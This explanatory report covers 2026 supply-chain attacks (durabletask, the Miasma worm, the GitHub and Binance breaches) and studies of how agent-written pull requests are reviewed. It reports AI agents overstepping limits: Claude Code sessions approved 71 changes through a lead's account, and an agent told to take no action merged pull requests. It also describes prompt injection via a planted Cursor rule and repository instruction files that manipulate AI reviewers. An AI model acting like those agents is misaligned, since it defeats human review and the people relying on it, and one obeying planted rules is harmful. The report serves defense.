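Wiz's *durabletask* traces the attack to a GitHub account that the attackers had taken over in an earlier supply-chain attack. The account had access to the durabletask repository, and the attackers used it to extract the repository's stored secrets in about eight minutes. These included a token for PyPI, the public registry for Python packages. The first malicious version appeared a little over an hour later.

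Attackers uploaded three malicious versions of Microsoft's durabletask package directly to PyPI, so the project's release pipeline never ran. On Linux systems, the code stole cloud credentials, passwords and other secrets. According to the timeline in *Microsoft's durabletask PyPI Package Compromised in Supply Chain Attack* (Kurmi, 2026), Microsoft confirmed the removal of all three versions 1 hour and 45 minutes after the first appeared.

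None of this required a coding agent. A thief who had only Ana's GitHub token could do the same to her team's shared secrets.

### The Miasma worm

Attackers soon combined stolen accounts with files that could infect a developer's colleagues. In May the criminal group TeamPCP released the code of its worm, Mini Shai-Hulud, so that others could use it. OpenSourceMalware's *Miasma Blight Reaches Microsoft* describes Miasma as a renamed version of the worm with added tools for stealing cloud credentials. Because the code was public, different people may have carried out different Miasma attacks.

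The Miasma worm steals credentials from an infected machine and uses them to copy itself into other repositories and packages. People who open those repositories or install those packages may then expose new credentials to it. Unlike the experimental worms that spread through conversations between agents, Miasma doesn't need a model to follow its instructions at every step.

Red Hat, a software company, was an early victim. Its *RHSB-2026-006 Supply chain compromise of @redhat-cloud-services npm packages* (2026) reports that malware in a VS Code extension compromised a GitHub account. On May 29 the attackers used that account to alter packages and configuration files. The altered configuration files would infect other developers who opened the same folders. Red Hat contained the extension on June 1, revoked the stolen tokens and removed 32 compromised packages from npm. It found no affected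 products.

Microsoft (2026) counted more than 90 malicious versions of those packages. Red Hat's pipeline had published them in the normal way, with short-lived credentials, and they carried genuine signed records of their origin. Such a record identifies the pipeline that built a package but doesn't prove that anyone approved the code. The lack of a record had helped StepSecurity spot the unauthorized Cline release, but the Red Hat packages would have passed a check for one.

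Microsoft also found that the malware could delete a user's files if someone revoked a decoy token it had planted. A team may therefore have to isolate the infected machine and remove the malware before revoking stolen credentials, rather than revoking them immediately as is usually advised.

### How opening a project could infect a colleague

By June 3 a version of Miasma was adding startup files for several agents and editors directly to GitHub repositories. SafeDep's *Miasma Worm Targets AI Coding Agents via GitHub Repos* (2026) examines a commit to mantine-datatable, a component for displaying tables on web pages. The commit was described as a dependency update, but it added the worm and five ways to start it.

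| Tool | What started the worm | Did an AI model have to obey an instruction? |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Starting a session in the project | No |
| Gemini CLI | Starting a session in the project | No |
| Cursor | The agent following a planted rule | Yes |
| VS Code | Opening the project folder | No |
| The project's test command | Running the tests | No |

Only the Cursor rule was a prompt injection. In Claude Code and Gemini CLI, the program itself ran a command from the project's settings before the model was involved, so even a model trained to refuse every harmful instruction would not have stopped it. The attack through VS Code needed no agent, so a developer who avoided AI tools could still infect a machine by opening the folder or running the tests.

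Downloading the repository was safe as long as nobody opened it in one of these tools or ran its tests. According to SafeDep's analysis, opening it ran the worm with no further action by the developer. That claim is probably too strong. SafeDep's *Config Files That Run Code* explains that most such tools first ask whether to trust the project, though developers often accept without reading the question.

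Colleagues may be more exposed than strangers here, because Ben's tools may apply his old approval of the project to startup files added later through Ana's stolen account. Phoenix Security's *Miasma. The Worm That Lives Inside Your AI Tools* describes this route from one developer to another. The worm writes its files to every branch the stolen account can change and runs when a colleague gets one of those branches and opens an AI tool.

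An automated attack can also spread faster than a person can respond. The worm added the same files to five of the mantine-datatable maintainer's repositories in 49 seconds.

### How many repositories Miasma reached

SafeDep searched GitHub and found 123 public repositories with the worm's startup files. This was an undercount because GitHub's code search covers only each repository's default branch. The results included Microsoft's durabletask repository and a Microsoft sample project for training language models.

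In *Miasma Worm Hits Microsoft Again*, Kurmi (2026) reports that the attackers changed the durabletask repository on June 5, using the same contributor account as in May. Later that day, GitHub disabled 73 Microsoft repositories within 105 seconds, according to OpenSourceMalware, which listed every one.

It isn't established that the worm infected all 73, though some headlines implied it did. OpenSourceMalware itself called the connection between the shutdown and the worm circumstantial. The notice on the disabled pages, quoted by The Hacker News (2026), mentioned only a violation of GitHub's terms of service. 404 Media's *Microsoft Hacked to Deliver Malware to Claude and Gemini Users* also described the exact extent of the breach as unclear.

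Microsoft gave a more limited account, with a spokesperson telling the news site BleepingComputer that the company had "temporarily removed some repositories as we investigated potential malicious content". Toulas (2026), in *GitHub disables Microsoft repos pushing password-stealing malware*, adds that Microsoft had warned a small number of customers and had restored all the repositories by June 9. The evidence therefore supports a count of two infected Microsoft repositories and 73 disabled ones, though the number infected may lie between those figures.

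The shutdown also stopped deployments at other companies, because one disabled repository contained a component their pipelines used to send software to Microsoft's cloud. This happened even at companies where nobody had opened an infected project. For some teams, the interruption may have been the main harm from the incident.

### Infections and credentials that survived the cleanup

On June 11 SafeDep checked the 123 repositories on its published list again.

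| State on June 11 | Repositories | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Still infected | 86 | 70% |
| Cleaned and still public | 21 | 17% |
| Disabled, deleted or made private | 16 | 13% |

Most of the cleaned repositories belonged to companies or to maintainers whose cases had attracted attention. A new search found more infected repositories, bringing the current total back to 123. They belonged to 56 accounts and had 665 infected branches between them.

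Some maintainers had cleaned only the main branch. The developers of MeterSphere, a software-testing platform, removed the worm from the main branch of one repository on June 8, but SafeDep found it on three other branches three days later. An infected side branch endangers only people who switch to it, so the 665 branches were not equally risky. But switching branches is a normal part of reviewing a colleague's work.

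The worm's commits were also hard to recognize in a project's history. Of the 808 that SafeDep examined, 805 carried the name of a real maintainer, and many had false dates from years earlier. Searching for unfamiliar authors would have missed nearly all of them. SafeDep recommends searching every branch for the worm's file.

Stolen credentials could remain usable even longer. The maintainer of mantine-datatable replaced his tokens and rebuilt both of his laptops in May, but in June the attackers got in with a GitHub token created on January 17. SafeDep thinks this token was probably stolen in an earlier attack on another package. GitHub can issue many tokens under one authorization for an app, and revoking one token leaves the others working, so the maintainer had to revoke the whole authorization to cut off access completely.

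It is less clear why the durabletask contributor's account was still useful to attackers 17 days after the first incident. Kurmi says that Microsoft or the contributor may have failed to replace all the exposed credentials, or that the worm may have stolen new ones. Toulas notes that nobody has confirmed the suspicion of an incomplete cleanup.

These cases show that a team should measure an attack's length by how long the exposed credentials work, as well as how long the malicious package is available. The malicious Cline package was available for about eight hours, and the durabletask package for less than two. But Cline's token worked for eight days after the attempted repair, and the mantine-datatable maintainer's token was still usable after almost five months. If a team closes an incident when the package is removed, the attacker may still have the access needed for another attack.

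### Which steps needed an agent

Most of the methods in these attacks were older than coding agents.

| Attack | What an agent contributed | What worked without an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon Q, 2025 | It was supposed to carry out the planted instruction | Access to the repository and the official release |
| Nx, 2025 | It searched the victim's computer for secrets | The malicious package and the theft of data |
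| Cline, 2026 | It probably let a stranger run commands in the pipeline | Cache tampering, token theft and publication |
| durabletask package, May 2026 | Nothing | The entire attack |
| Miasma, 2026 | Cursor's agent could start the worm by following a rule | The other startup methods and the spread through stolen credentials |

The agent probably made the greatest difference at Cline. Opening an issue is normally harmless because the pipeline treats it as text. Cline passed that text to an agent that could run commands, which gave every GitHub user a possible way into the release process. Khan advised removing the agent's ability to run commands and edit files, since it could sort issues without either, and not using a shared cache in any job with publishing credentials. Either change would have blocked the route Khan described, even if the agent still followed an attacker's instructions.

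Miasma used agent software mainly as another place to put a startup command, so calling it an AI worm is misleading if that suggests the infections depended on fooling a model. The extra place gave the worm more opportunities to run. However, the available counts are of repositories, not infected computers, so they can't be used to estimate how many developers the worm reached through Claude Code who would have avoided it in VS Code.

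Waiting briefly before installing new packages would have helped against several of these attacks. Likhith recommends two days, which is longer than the malicious versions of Cline and durabletask were available. Waiting can work even if every developer does it, because security companies scan new releases automatically. It would also delay urgent security fixes, so teams need a way to make exceptions for them.

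That delay doesn't protect against startup files in a repository, because developers receive those files with the code. SafeDep recommends reviewing changes to agent and editor settings as carefully as changes to the program. Review won't help if people can open an infected branch before anyone reviews it. Microsoft found that the version of Miasma in the Red Hat packages avoided protected branches and wrote to unprotected ones. If Ana and Ben protect only the main branch, an attacker can still use Ana's stolen account to put a startup file on the branch that Ben opens to review her work.

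## Attacks that began on one employee's computer

In two of the largest breaches of 2026, attackers got into a company through an employee's computer. At GitHub in May, one infected computer led to the theft of about 3,800 internal repositories. At the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, attackers moved from one engineer's computer to two others and in October stole about $6.3 billion. The GitHub attack didn't depend on an AI tool, but the Binance attackers used one in a way the company hasn't explained.

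### From TanStack to a GitHub employee

The GitHub breach began with an attack on TanStack, a collection of open-source tools for building web apps. Attackers put malware into TanStack's npm packages and used it to obtain the GitHub credentials of a developer at Nx, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *GitHub Breach Traced to Malicious 'Nx Console' VS Code Extension*. Nx is the build tool whose packages attackers poisoned in August 2025. The TanStack attack also affected OpenAI, Mistral AI and Grafana Labs.

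On May 18, someone posing as that developer published a malicious version of Nx Console, an extension for running Nx from the VS Code editor. The extension had 2.2 million installs and a verified publisher badge, and no other Nx administrator had to approve the release. The malicious version appeared at 12:30 UTC, and Microsoft had removed it from its marketplace by 12:48.

Eighteen minutes was long enough because VS Code and similar editors update their extensions automatically. Raphael Silva, a researcher at the security company Aikido, told The Hacker News that this lets anyone who controls a release send code to every machine running the extension, with no review or waiting period. One of those machines belonged to a GitHub employee. The extension had 2.2 million installs, but most of those editors probably didn't check for updates during the eighteen minutes, so the install count is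 a poor estimate of the number of victims.

The malicious version of the editor extension looked and worked like the real one, but when it started, it also ran a command that downloaded malware from a commit the attackers had planted in Nx's own repository. They had disguised the command as routine MCP setup, which was a good disguise because developers now see such steps often. The attack did not depend on an AI model, so a developer who had never used a coding agent could have been the victim.

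Nx now requires two administrators to approve each release. This should stop an attacker who has only one developer's credentials, provided nobody can publish outside the pipeline, as someone did at Cline. For users, the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Alert* (2026) recommends turning off automatic extension updates in high-security environments and allowing only approved tools. A list of approved names would probably have included Nx Console, so the list also needs to specify versions.

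### What the attackers took from GitHub

The malware collected credentials from a computer's files and memory. It looked for private keys and for npm, GitHub and Amazon cloud tokens, and it could take the contents of a 1Password vault if the user was signed in to 1Password's command-line tool. The Hacker News reports that it could also take Claude Code's configuration. An agent's configuration can include keys for the services it connects to, so a thief may gain some of the agent's access without running the agent. GitHub hasn't said which of these items the malware found on its employee's computer.

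The attackers supplied the figure of 3,800 repositories. GitHub called it "directionally consistent" with its own findings in its *Investigation update* (2026). The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security says the repositories contained proprietary source code and internal configuration data. TeamPCP, the group whose worm was the basis for Miasma, claimed responsibility and offered the data for sale.

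GitHub said it had no evidence that the breach affected customer information stored outside its internal repositories, including in customers' own repositories. But some of the internal repositories contained customer information, such as excerpts from support conversations. GitHub made this assessment two days after the breach and promised a fuller report at the end of its investigation.

GitHub isolated the computer on the day of the attack and began replacing its most important secrets. Eight days later, it announced that it was also replacing the key it uses to sign updates for GitHub Enterprise Server, a version of GitHub that companies run themselves. It described this as a precaution and said that all the files it was offering for download were genuine. Customers who had never installed the infected extension that was on the GitHub employee's computer still had urgent work to do, because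 their administrators had to install the new public key before they could apply any future update.

GitHub did not explain in these statements how the attackers got from one computer to 3,800 repositories. Judging by that number, the employee's account, or some credential on the machine, could probably read far more code than one person normally needs. If so, a credential with narrower access would have reduced the theft even with the malware running.

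### The infection that Binance caught

The Binance attack took months. On November 3, 2026, five days after the theft, the company published a preliminary report that refers to three engineers by letter.

| Engineer | How attackers got into the computer | What it gave them |
|---|---|---|
| A, who ran wallet systems | A tampered installer in June, then the AI tool on October 20 | Knowledge of the team in June and a deployment token in October |
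| B, a software engineer | A malicious coding test in September | Access to Binance's internal AI tool |
| C, who wrote wallet software | The AI tool on October 20 | A computer from which to launch the theft |

In June, Engineer A searched online for a popular AI coding tool and clicked a malicious advertisement that led to a tampered copy of Homebrew, a program for installing software on Macs. Binance's security team noticed the infection, replaced the computer and changed all the related credentials. By then the attackers had learned what Engineer A did and who else worked on the wallets, according to *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026).

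The headline of Landymore's (2026) article on the news site Futurism, *It Turns Out Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened*, blamed the theft on employees' "vibe coding" (letting an AI write code from loose instructions). The evidence doesn't support this, because the infected program was the installer, which Binance had removed four months before the theft. Demand for AI coding tools gave the attackers something to advertise, but they could have used any popular program as bait.

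### The coding test

The attackers returned in September with a fake job offer. Someone posing as a project director contacted Engineer B through a genuine recruitment site. After interviews with a supposed human resources officer and a supposed chief executive, Engineer B agreed to download a coding test onto a work computer.

The test contained malicious code that ran during setup, replaced part of a real development tool and connected the machine to the attackers' server. *Fake Interview of Software Engineer Led to Binance Mega-Heist* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that Binance's security software missed the code. *Binance CEO says ‘months-long campaign’ led to $6.3 billion theft* (Greig, 2026) adds that the attackers also removed traces of the initial break-in.

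Binance says it had stopped 57 other suspected North Korean attempts that year, many of them using similar tricks. Even very good defenses are likely to fail at some point against that many attempts. If each attempt independently had a 2% chance of success (an invented figure), the chance of at least one of the 57 succeeding would be 68%. A company in this position has to plan for an attacker gaining control of an engineer's computer.

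### From one engineer's computer to the wallets

On October 20, the attackers used Engineer B's computer and an internal AI tool to take control of Engineer A's and Engineer C's computers. On Engineer A's computer, they found a token for deploying containers, which are packaged programs that run on a company's servers. Anyone with the token could start a new program inside Binance's systems.

Nine days later, on the evening of October 29, the attackers logged on to Engineer C's computer, used Engineer A's credentials to deploy a container, and ran a script that sent requests to Binance's signing service, which authorizes transfers from the exchange's wallets. The transfers began at 20:05 UTC. Within four minutes, the attackers had taken almost $400 million in several currencies, and they then took about $1.4 billion in bitcoin.

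They then used the signing service to give a program they controlled partial rights over one of Binance's Ethereum wallets. Onchain Diary's *Binance Hack* explains that no single key could cancel those rights, so Binance's staff had to work out a procedure for doing so while the theft continued. Binance told customers that it lost valuable time as a result. The last unauthorized transfer went through at 23:56, nearly four hours after the first.

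The attackers apparently never needed the wallets' secret keys. Binance's *Security Incident Update*, issued a few hours after the theft, said the company had found no evidence that any had leaked. The signing service worked as usual for the attackers, who had reached it with an employee's credentials, much as npm had accepted Cline's stolen token.

By November 3, about $2.85 billion of the stolen assets had been frozen or intercepted, mostly through the companies that issue or exchange them.

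Digital Journal's *Binance reveals hackers used fake job interviews, malicious code in $6-bn heist* (2026) reports that Binance had replaced 98% of the affected assets from its own funds. The FBI blamed a North Korean group known as TraderTraitor, and North Korea denied any role.

### What the AI tool may have done

Binance lists "compromised internal AI tooling" among the attackers' techniques. It has not said publicly what the tool was, what it could do, or how it helped the attackers reach two more computers. The tool may not have been a coding agent.

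At least three explanations fit the published account. The attackers may have sent the tool requests in Engineer B's name, if the tool could run commands on colleagues' machines. They may have planted text that manipulated the tool when Engineers A and C used it. Or they may have altered the tool's software or settings so that it delivered malware to other users.

The simplest explanation is that the attackers sent the tool requests, since they already controlled Engineer B's computer. But "compromised" could also mean that they tampered with the tool. Binance later rebuilt the tool and its access controls, which would make sense in any of these cases. Other companies would need different defenses for each of the three possibilities.

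Some accounts go further than the evidence supports. Constantin writes in the opening of an otherwise careful article that the hackers used the AI tool to take control of the wallets. In Binance's account, the hackers used the tool to get into the engineers' computers, then used the deployment token and the signing service to reach the wallets. Makhana Mornings' *Binance’s incident report puts developer access in focus* (2026) rightly notes that Binance's report doesn't establish that an autonomous AI planned or carried out the theft.

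Early accounts of a breach can also change. On October 30, Binance suspected that one laptop had been compromised. Four days later, it described three compromised engineers and an AI tool.

### Was the AI tool the only new element?

In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, Ori Segal, chief executive of the security company Cybore, argues that the victim's use of AI was new, not the attackers'. The other elements were a poisoned package manager, a fake recruiter, a malicious file, reused credentials and a deployment permission that was too broad, and Segal said that "none of it required a model."

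The list of older methods is well supported. Greig notes that the attack resembles dozens of others by North Korean hackers over the previous five years. Segal also claims that the Binance theft was the first large incident to raise the question of what hackers can do with a victim's own AI tools. That is more doubtful, because the large 2025 attack through Nx packages had already used victims' own coding agents against them, though the Binance theft involved far more money.

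The AI tool was the newest element of the attack, but it may not have been the most important. If it had been unable to affect colleagues' computers, the attackers would have needed another way to get from Engineer B's computer to Engineer A's. They might have found one, because they had weeks to look and knew whom they wanted to reach. If Engineer A's computer had held no deployment token, or if each deployment had needed a second person's approval, the attackers would have lacked the route they used to reach the wallets, even with control of all three computers. A limit on large transfers could have reduced the loss even after they reached the wallets.

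Segal's main advice is to run unfamiliar code on a virtual machine, a simulated computer that the user can delete afterward. This would probably have stopped the coding test from infecting Engineer B's work computer. It would have helped less in June, because Engineer A wanted Homebrew on the work computer and had no obvious reason to distrust it. Segal also points out that employees who are secretly looking for a new job have a reason not to report a suspicious coding test.

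Tyler Reguly of the security company Fortra told Muncaster that companies need tighter control over what employees can download and run, but acknowledged that developers' laptops are among the hardest to lock down without disrupting work. That is a good reason to put the strictest limits on deployment and signing, where fewer people need access and a delay does less harm.

### Binance's repairs

Binance has announced a repair for most of the failures in its account. Muncaster and Greig give the fullest lists.

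| What went wrong | What Binance says it has done |
|---|---|
| Malware got past security software | Replaced affected computers, tightened device controls and improved security scans |
| The AI tool helped attackers reach colleagues | Rebuilt the tool and its access controls |
| Stolen credentials allowed a deployment | Retired the engineers' credentials and tokens |
| The signing service accepted the attackers' requests | Rebuilt the wallet system and strengthened its risk controls |
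| The intruders went unnoticed for weeks | Improved its AI-based detection of unusual behavior |
| Staff had to invent a way to revoke access | Took steps to respond to incidents faster |

These descriptions are too general to show whether the same attack would now fail. Revoking a stolen token makes it useless, for example, but an attacker who stole a new token with the same permissions could do just as much with it. Binance hasn't said whether the new tokens have fewer permissions, or whether a second person must now approve deployments to the wallet systems.

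Outside reviewers may be able to answer such questions. Binance has hired Google's security firm Mandiant, along with SlowMist and Verichains (Bulusu, 2026, *Binance taps Google’s Mandiant, others for security audit after $6.3bn breach*). Tuoi Tre News' *Vietnamese cybersecurity firm selected to review Binance security after $6.3bn heist* (2026) says Verichains will carry out a comprehensive independent review. None of the three firms appears to have published findings by early December, so the public account of the AI tool still comes only from Binance.

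### What a new computer doesn't fix

After the June infection, Binance did much of what security teams recommend. It found the malware, replaced the computer and changed the credentials. Yet in October, Engineer A's computer held a token that could be used to reach the wallets. If Binance changed every related credential in June, that token was issued later, and Engineer A's job was still as attractive to attackers as it had been before the cleanup.

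Binance also couldn't take back what the attackers had learned about who ran its wallet systems. This knowledge would have helped them choose Engineers A and C once they controlled Engineer B's computer. GitHub has a similar problem on a larger scale. It can replace every key in the stolen repositories, but the thieves still have the code and can search it for flaws or for clues about how GitHub's systems fit together.

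At both companies, the damage depended on permissions that existed before the attack. An Nx developer could publish an extension without a colleague's approval, and a program on one GitHub employee's computer gave access to thousands of repositories. At Binance, Engineer B's access to an AI tool put two colleagues at risk. Nothing in the published account suggests that Engineer C made a mistake.

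After an infection like the one in June, a security team should therefore also look beyond the infected computer. It can warn the colleagues whose names and roles the attacker has seen, and check what an attacker could do from each of their computers. For Engineer A, that check might have led Binance to stop letting the engineer deploy wallet software from a laptop also used to browse the web.

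## How agent-authored commits are reviewed in practice

A colleague's review is often a team's last chance to stop a harmful change before everyone else runs it. Nx began requiring a second approver for releases only after the attack in May 2026. Many teams already require one for code changes, and studies of public repositories give some idea of how well this works when an agent wrote the change.

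### The AIDev dataset

Most of these studies use AIDev, a collection of agent-authored pull requests from public GitHub repositories. The first version, described in *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0* (2025), contained 456,535 pull requests. *AIDev* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2026) describes a larger version, with 932,791 pull requests by five agents up to August 1, 2025. Comments and reviews are available for a subset of 33,596, from 2,807 repositories with more than 100 stars.

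Codex wrote almost two thirds of the pull requests in the subset. *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (2026) reports that 22 repositories supplied half of the pull requests and that one repository supplied 8,913, while the median repository supplied two. An average over the whole subset therefore mostly reflects Codex and a few very busy projects.

*Comparing AI Coding Agents* (2026) used a filtered sample of 7,156 pull requests, and maintainers accepted 69.3% of them. The security study identified 1,293 pull requests whose main purpose was to prevent or fix a security problem.

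| Agent | Pull requests in the subset | Accepted, filtered sample | Merged, security-related only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 21,799 | 77.9% | 86.6% |
| GitHub Copilot | 4,970 | 68.0% | 49.6% |
| Devin | 4,827 | 61.6% | 52.1% |
| Cursor | 1,541 | 74.5% | 76.5% |
| Claude Code | 459 | 71.9% | 58.6% |

These rates are a poor guide to which agent writes the safest code. Maintainers can merge a flawed change or reject a good one they no longer need. People also use the agents differently. For example, 81% of Copilot's security-related pull requests addressed an existing issue, compared with 2% of Codex's. The last column covers attempts to improve security, so it doesn't measure how often agents introduce vulnerabilities.

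Comparing agents and people within the same projects removes some of these differences. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) did this for 1,059 agent and 953 human pull requests in five repositories, where nearly all the agent work came from Devin. Maintainers merged 41% of the agent pull requests and 80% of the human ones. Someone other than the author approved 35% of the agent pull requests and 53% of the human ones, and almost all of those approved were merged. Much of the remaining gap came from people merging their own work without anyone else's approval. Of the human pull requests that nobody else had approved, 61% were merged, usually by the author, compared with 12% of the unapproved agent ones.

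### How much goes unreviewed

*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski et al., 2026) reports that 61% of the agent pull requests in the AIDev subset received no review. Within shared repositories, however, 29% of agent pull requests and 35% of human ones had no review. Based on the paper's counts, a person took part in reviewing about 30% of the agent pull requests and 31% of the human ones. The high overall figure seems to come more from the kinds of repositories in which people use agents than from reviewers neglecting agents' work.

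About a quarter of people's comments on agent pull requests were commands to an AI tool, such as a request to fix something, compared with 2% on human pull requests. Duma and colleagues' total of 39,122 reviews equals the number of discussion comments in AIDev, so they may not have counted approvals without a comment as reviews.

Practice has changed since that data was collected. In *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) followed a different set of public projects over time. The share of merged agent pull requests with no human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 14% in early 2026, the same rate as for human-authored pull requests. Agent pull requests were still merged several times faster than human ones.

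Agarwal and colleagues warn that a small change in definitions can reverse such results. The hardest case to classify is a developer who asks an agent for a change and then reads the result. In their data, 40.1% of agent pull requests had been examined only by that developer, while the comparable figure for human pull requests was 21.5%. Agents' work gets more independent review than people's work if that developer counts as an independent reviewer, but less if the developer counts as the author.

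The second definition is the right one for shared exposure, because an attacker who controls Ana's session may also control what her agent tells her about the change. A useful check therefore has to come from someone else. The figures are not reassuring by that standard. *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful* (Yoshioka, Monno et al., 2026) found that the same account opened and merged 77.5% of merged agent pull requests and 57.6% of merged human ones.

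For *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026), researchers read 364 merged agent pull requests by hand and found no visible exchange of feedback and no correction by a reviewer in 79.1% of them. Reviewers had stepped in on 29 of 49 Copilot pull requests but only one of 167 from Codex. When a pull request was merged without discussion, the public history doesn't show whether a reviewer found the code fine or nobody looked at it.

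### How researchers recognize an agent's work

All these numbers depend on knowing which changes an agent wrote. Researchers usually look for the agent's own account, a branch name typical of the agent, or a line in the commit message naming the agent as co-author. *Agent or Human?* (Horikawa, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains why these signs can be missing. Claude Code lets users replace its co-author line, and Cursor lets them turn its line off. In the VS Code editor, the default for naming Copilot changed in three consecutive releases.

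Many pull requests that involve coding agents are not labeled as such. Barrak, Ksontini and Wehbe (2026), in *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?*, studied 349,156 pull requests that changed the configuration of servers and cloud services. Roughly 11,000 openly came from an agent. The researchers searched the commits and found traces of agents in about 27,000 more, which had looked like the work of people or ordinary bots. At a private company discussed below, only 229 of the 657 pull requests associated with agents carried an explicit marker.

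Software can't reliably identify agent commits that aren't labeled. Horikawa and colleagues removed the labels from commits in 1,226 repositories and trained detectors to tell agent commits from human ones. The best detector scored an agent commit higher than a human one 86% of the time. But agents had written only about 6% of the commits, so at most a third of those it flagged were written by agents. It relied mainly on the length of the message and the size of the change. The median Claude Code message had 73 words and the median human one had 10, but anyone could remove that difference by asking for shorter messages.

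Labels are useful for research and for tracing an agent's work after an incident, but they offer little protection against an attacker, who can leave them out or, like the Miasma worm, sign commits with a real maintainer's name.

### What human reviewers notice

A reviewer can read a change carefully and still miss a vulnerability. In *Less is More* (Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues, 2022), 150 people, most with at least three years of professional experience, reviewed code with security flaws in an online experiment. Asking them to focus on security made them eight times as likely to find a flaw. Adding a checklist, even one tailored to the flaws in that change, brought no significant further improvement.

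This is a large effect for one sentence of instruction. It suggests that reviewers in ordinary work, who mostly check whether a feature works, will miss many flaws they can recognize. But the participants knew they were in an experiment and had one change to read. A reviewer who gets the same reminder on every pull request may soon stop noticing it.

In *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026), a survey of 239 practitioners, most reported lower initial trust in AI-written pull requests. They said they looked harder at the size of the change and the expertise of the person who had prompted the agent, but the checks they described were much the same as for human work. Considering the prompter's expertise could also mislead reviewers, because even the most expert person on the team may be using a compromised agent.

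### What AI reviewers notice

Many teams now add an AI reviewer that comments on pull requests automatically. *GitHub's Copilot Code Review* (Amro and Alalfi, 2025) found that Copilot often missed serious vulnerabilities and commented mostly on style and typos. Models have improved a lot since then, and newer tests are more encouraging, though their headline figures need careful interpretation.

In *Broken by Default* (2026), models reviewed their own code after a formal verification tool had proved it vulnerable. They flagged 70 of 89 cases (78.7%). Because every case was vulnerable, a model that flagged everything would have scored 100%.

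A reviewer may be right to block a change but misidentify the flaw. In *From Verdict to Diagnosis*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether reviewers blocked vulnerable pull requests and whether they named the actual flaw. They compared CodeRabbit, a widely used commercial reviewer, with their own system, PRGuard. On 12 real vulnerabilities, each system blocked 10 of the changes. PRGuard correctly explained all 10 of its blocks, while CodeRabbit correctly explained only four. The comparison favored PRGuard because the researchers had used it to find those 12 flaws. On 31 other cases, the gap was smaller. PRGuard named 1.38 times as many of the flaws as CodeRabbit did, and the two had nearly the same blocking rate.

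An AI reviewer's explanation for blocking a change matters because the coding agent will act on it. If the reviewer blocks Ana's change over a harmless problem, her agent will fix that problem and resubmit the change with the real flaw still in it. The reviewer will then no longer have its original reason to block the change.

False alarms also cause problems. *Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?* (2026) used developers' replies to judge CodeRabbit's comments on real projects and found that 35.8% of the issues CodeRabbit raised were false positives. Agents may act on such comments without questioning them. In *Fixed or Deleted?* (2026), two Claude models received Copilot's reviews of 24 pull requests that broke a project's rules and five that didn't. The reviews did not significantly increase the share of violations that the models repaired. On the five clean pull requests, each model edited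 the code in 12 of 15 runs, though nothing needed fixing.

False alarms become a serious problem when real attacks are rare. Suppose one pull request in 1,000 is malicious, and an AI reviewer blocks 80% of malicious changes and 10% of good ones (all three figures are invented). Among 1,000 pull requests, it will wrongly block about 100 and have an 80% chance of catching the malicious one. People who have to override about 125 false alarms for each attack caught will probably start overriding them by habit, much as they approve permission requests.

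GitInject showed that an attacker can also manipulate an AI reviewer through instruction files in the repository, a weakness that human colleagues don't share.

### One person in two roles

The two-person rule depends on different accounts representing different people. If Ana directs an agent and then approves its change, GitHub may count two participants even though only one person was involved.

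GitHub has closed this gap for its own agent by not counting Ana's approval when she asked Copilot for the change. However, GitHub now also lets administrators count Copilot's own approval toward the required number (*Copilot code review can now approve pull requests*, 2026). The setting is off by default, and administrators can limit it to certain file paths. New commits cancel the approval, as they would a person's.

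The table shows what a rule of one required approval guarantees in different arrangements. It counts Ana, who gave the agent its task.

| Who opens the pull request | Whose approval is enough | People who must be involved |
|---|---|---|
| Ana's agent, through her account | Ben's | Two |
| Copilot, at Ana's request | Ben's | Two |
| Another company's agent, through its own account, at Ana's request | Probably Ana's | One |
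| Ana's agent, where Copilot may approve | Copilot's | One |
| Ana's agent, where Ben's agent can use his account | Ben's agent's | One |

The third row is an inference from the wording of GitHub's rule, which covers only GitHub's own agent. The last row describes something that has already happened at a private company.

*Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026) examines code review at Bashi AI, a London startup with three engineers, where Manji is the technical lead. From October 3, every change to the main branch needed an approval from an account other than the author's. By October 16 the team had merged 263 changes, not counting routine updates by a bot, and all of them met the rule. But 71 (27%) met it only because one of Manji's Claude Code sessions had approved them through Manji's account. Fifty-seven of those 71 changes also carried an agent's marker.

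Manji personally decided on some of the 71 changes and left others to the agents, but kept no record of which were which. GitHub recorded an ordinary approval by the technical lead for all of them. An engineer approved each of the other 192 changes. One of the two engineers said that AI agents drafted those reviews, which the engineer checked before posting.

The agents' ability to change the rule itself would have been even more useful to an attacker. Manji's account could change the repository's protection settings, so the sessions could too. On September 29, before the team began enforcing the rule continuously, a script set the number of required approvals to zero, merged one pull request and restored the setting ten seconds later. The team had a legitimate reason, but a compromised session with the same access could have merged any change this way.

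Written instructions were no substitute for restricting that access. In August, an agent told to do research and take no action merged two pull requests. Of the 45 corrections that the team later wrote down for its agents, only three were fully enforced by a technical control.

Manji recommends giving agents their own accounts, letting only humans change the protection settings, and requiring approval from a code owner, someone the repository names as responsible for particular files. Separate accounts aren't enough on their own, because on GitHub any account with permission to open pull requests can also submit reviews. Three days after the study ended, the team had not put these measures in place, so their effect is untested.

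### Practices aimed at shared files

A team can't give every change the same attention, and some files affect far more people than others. It makes sense to require a named owner's approval for changes to instruction files, pipeline files and lists of dependencies (the outside packages a project uses). The argument for this is based on attacks such as Miasma, which spread through startup files in repositories. No study seems to have compared teams with and without such owners. A team that lets Copilot approve changes can at least use the path setting to exclude these files.

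Hidden text is a problem because owners can't judge what they can't see. Removing it is better than displaying it, because an agent may follow the text before anyone reads it. Removal also stopped every attack that Nakibly and Babo replayed. In a file the team has to keep, though, an owner can object to hidden text only if it is displayed.

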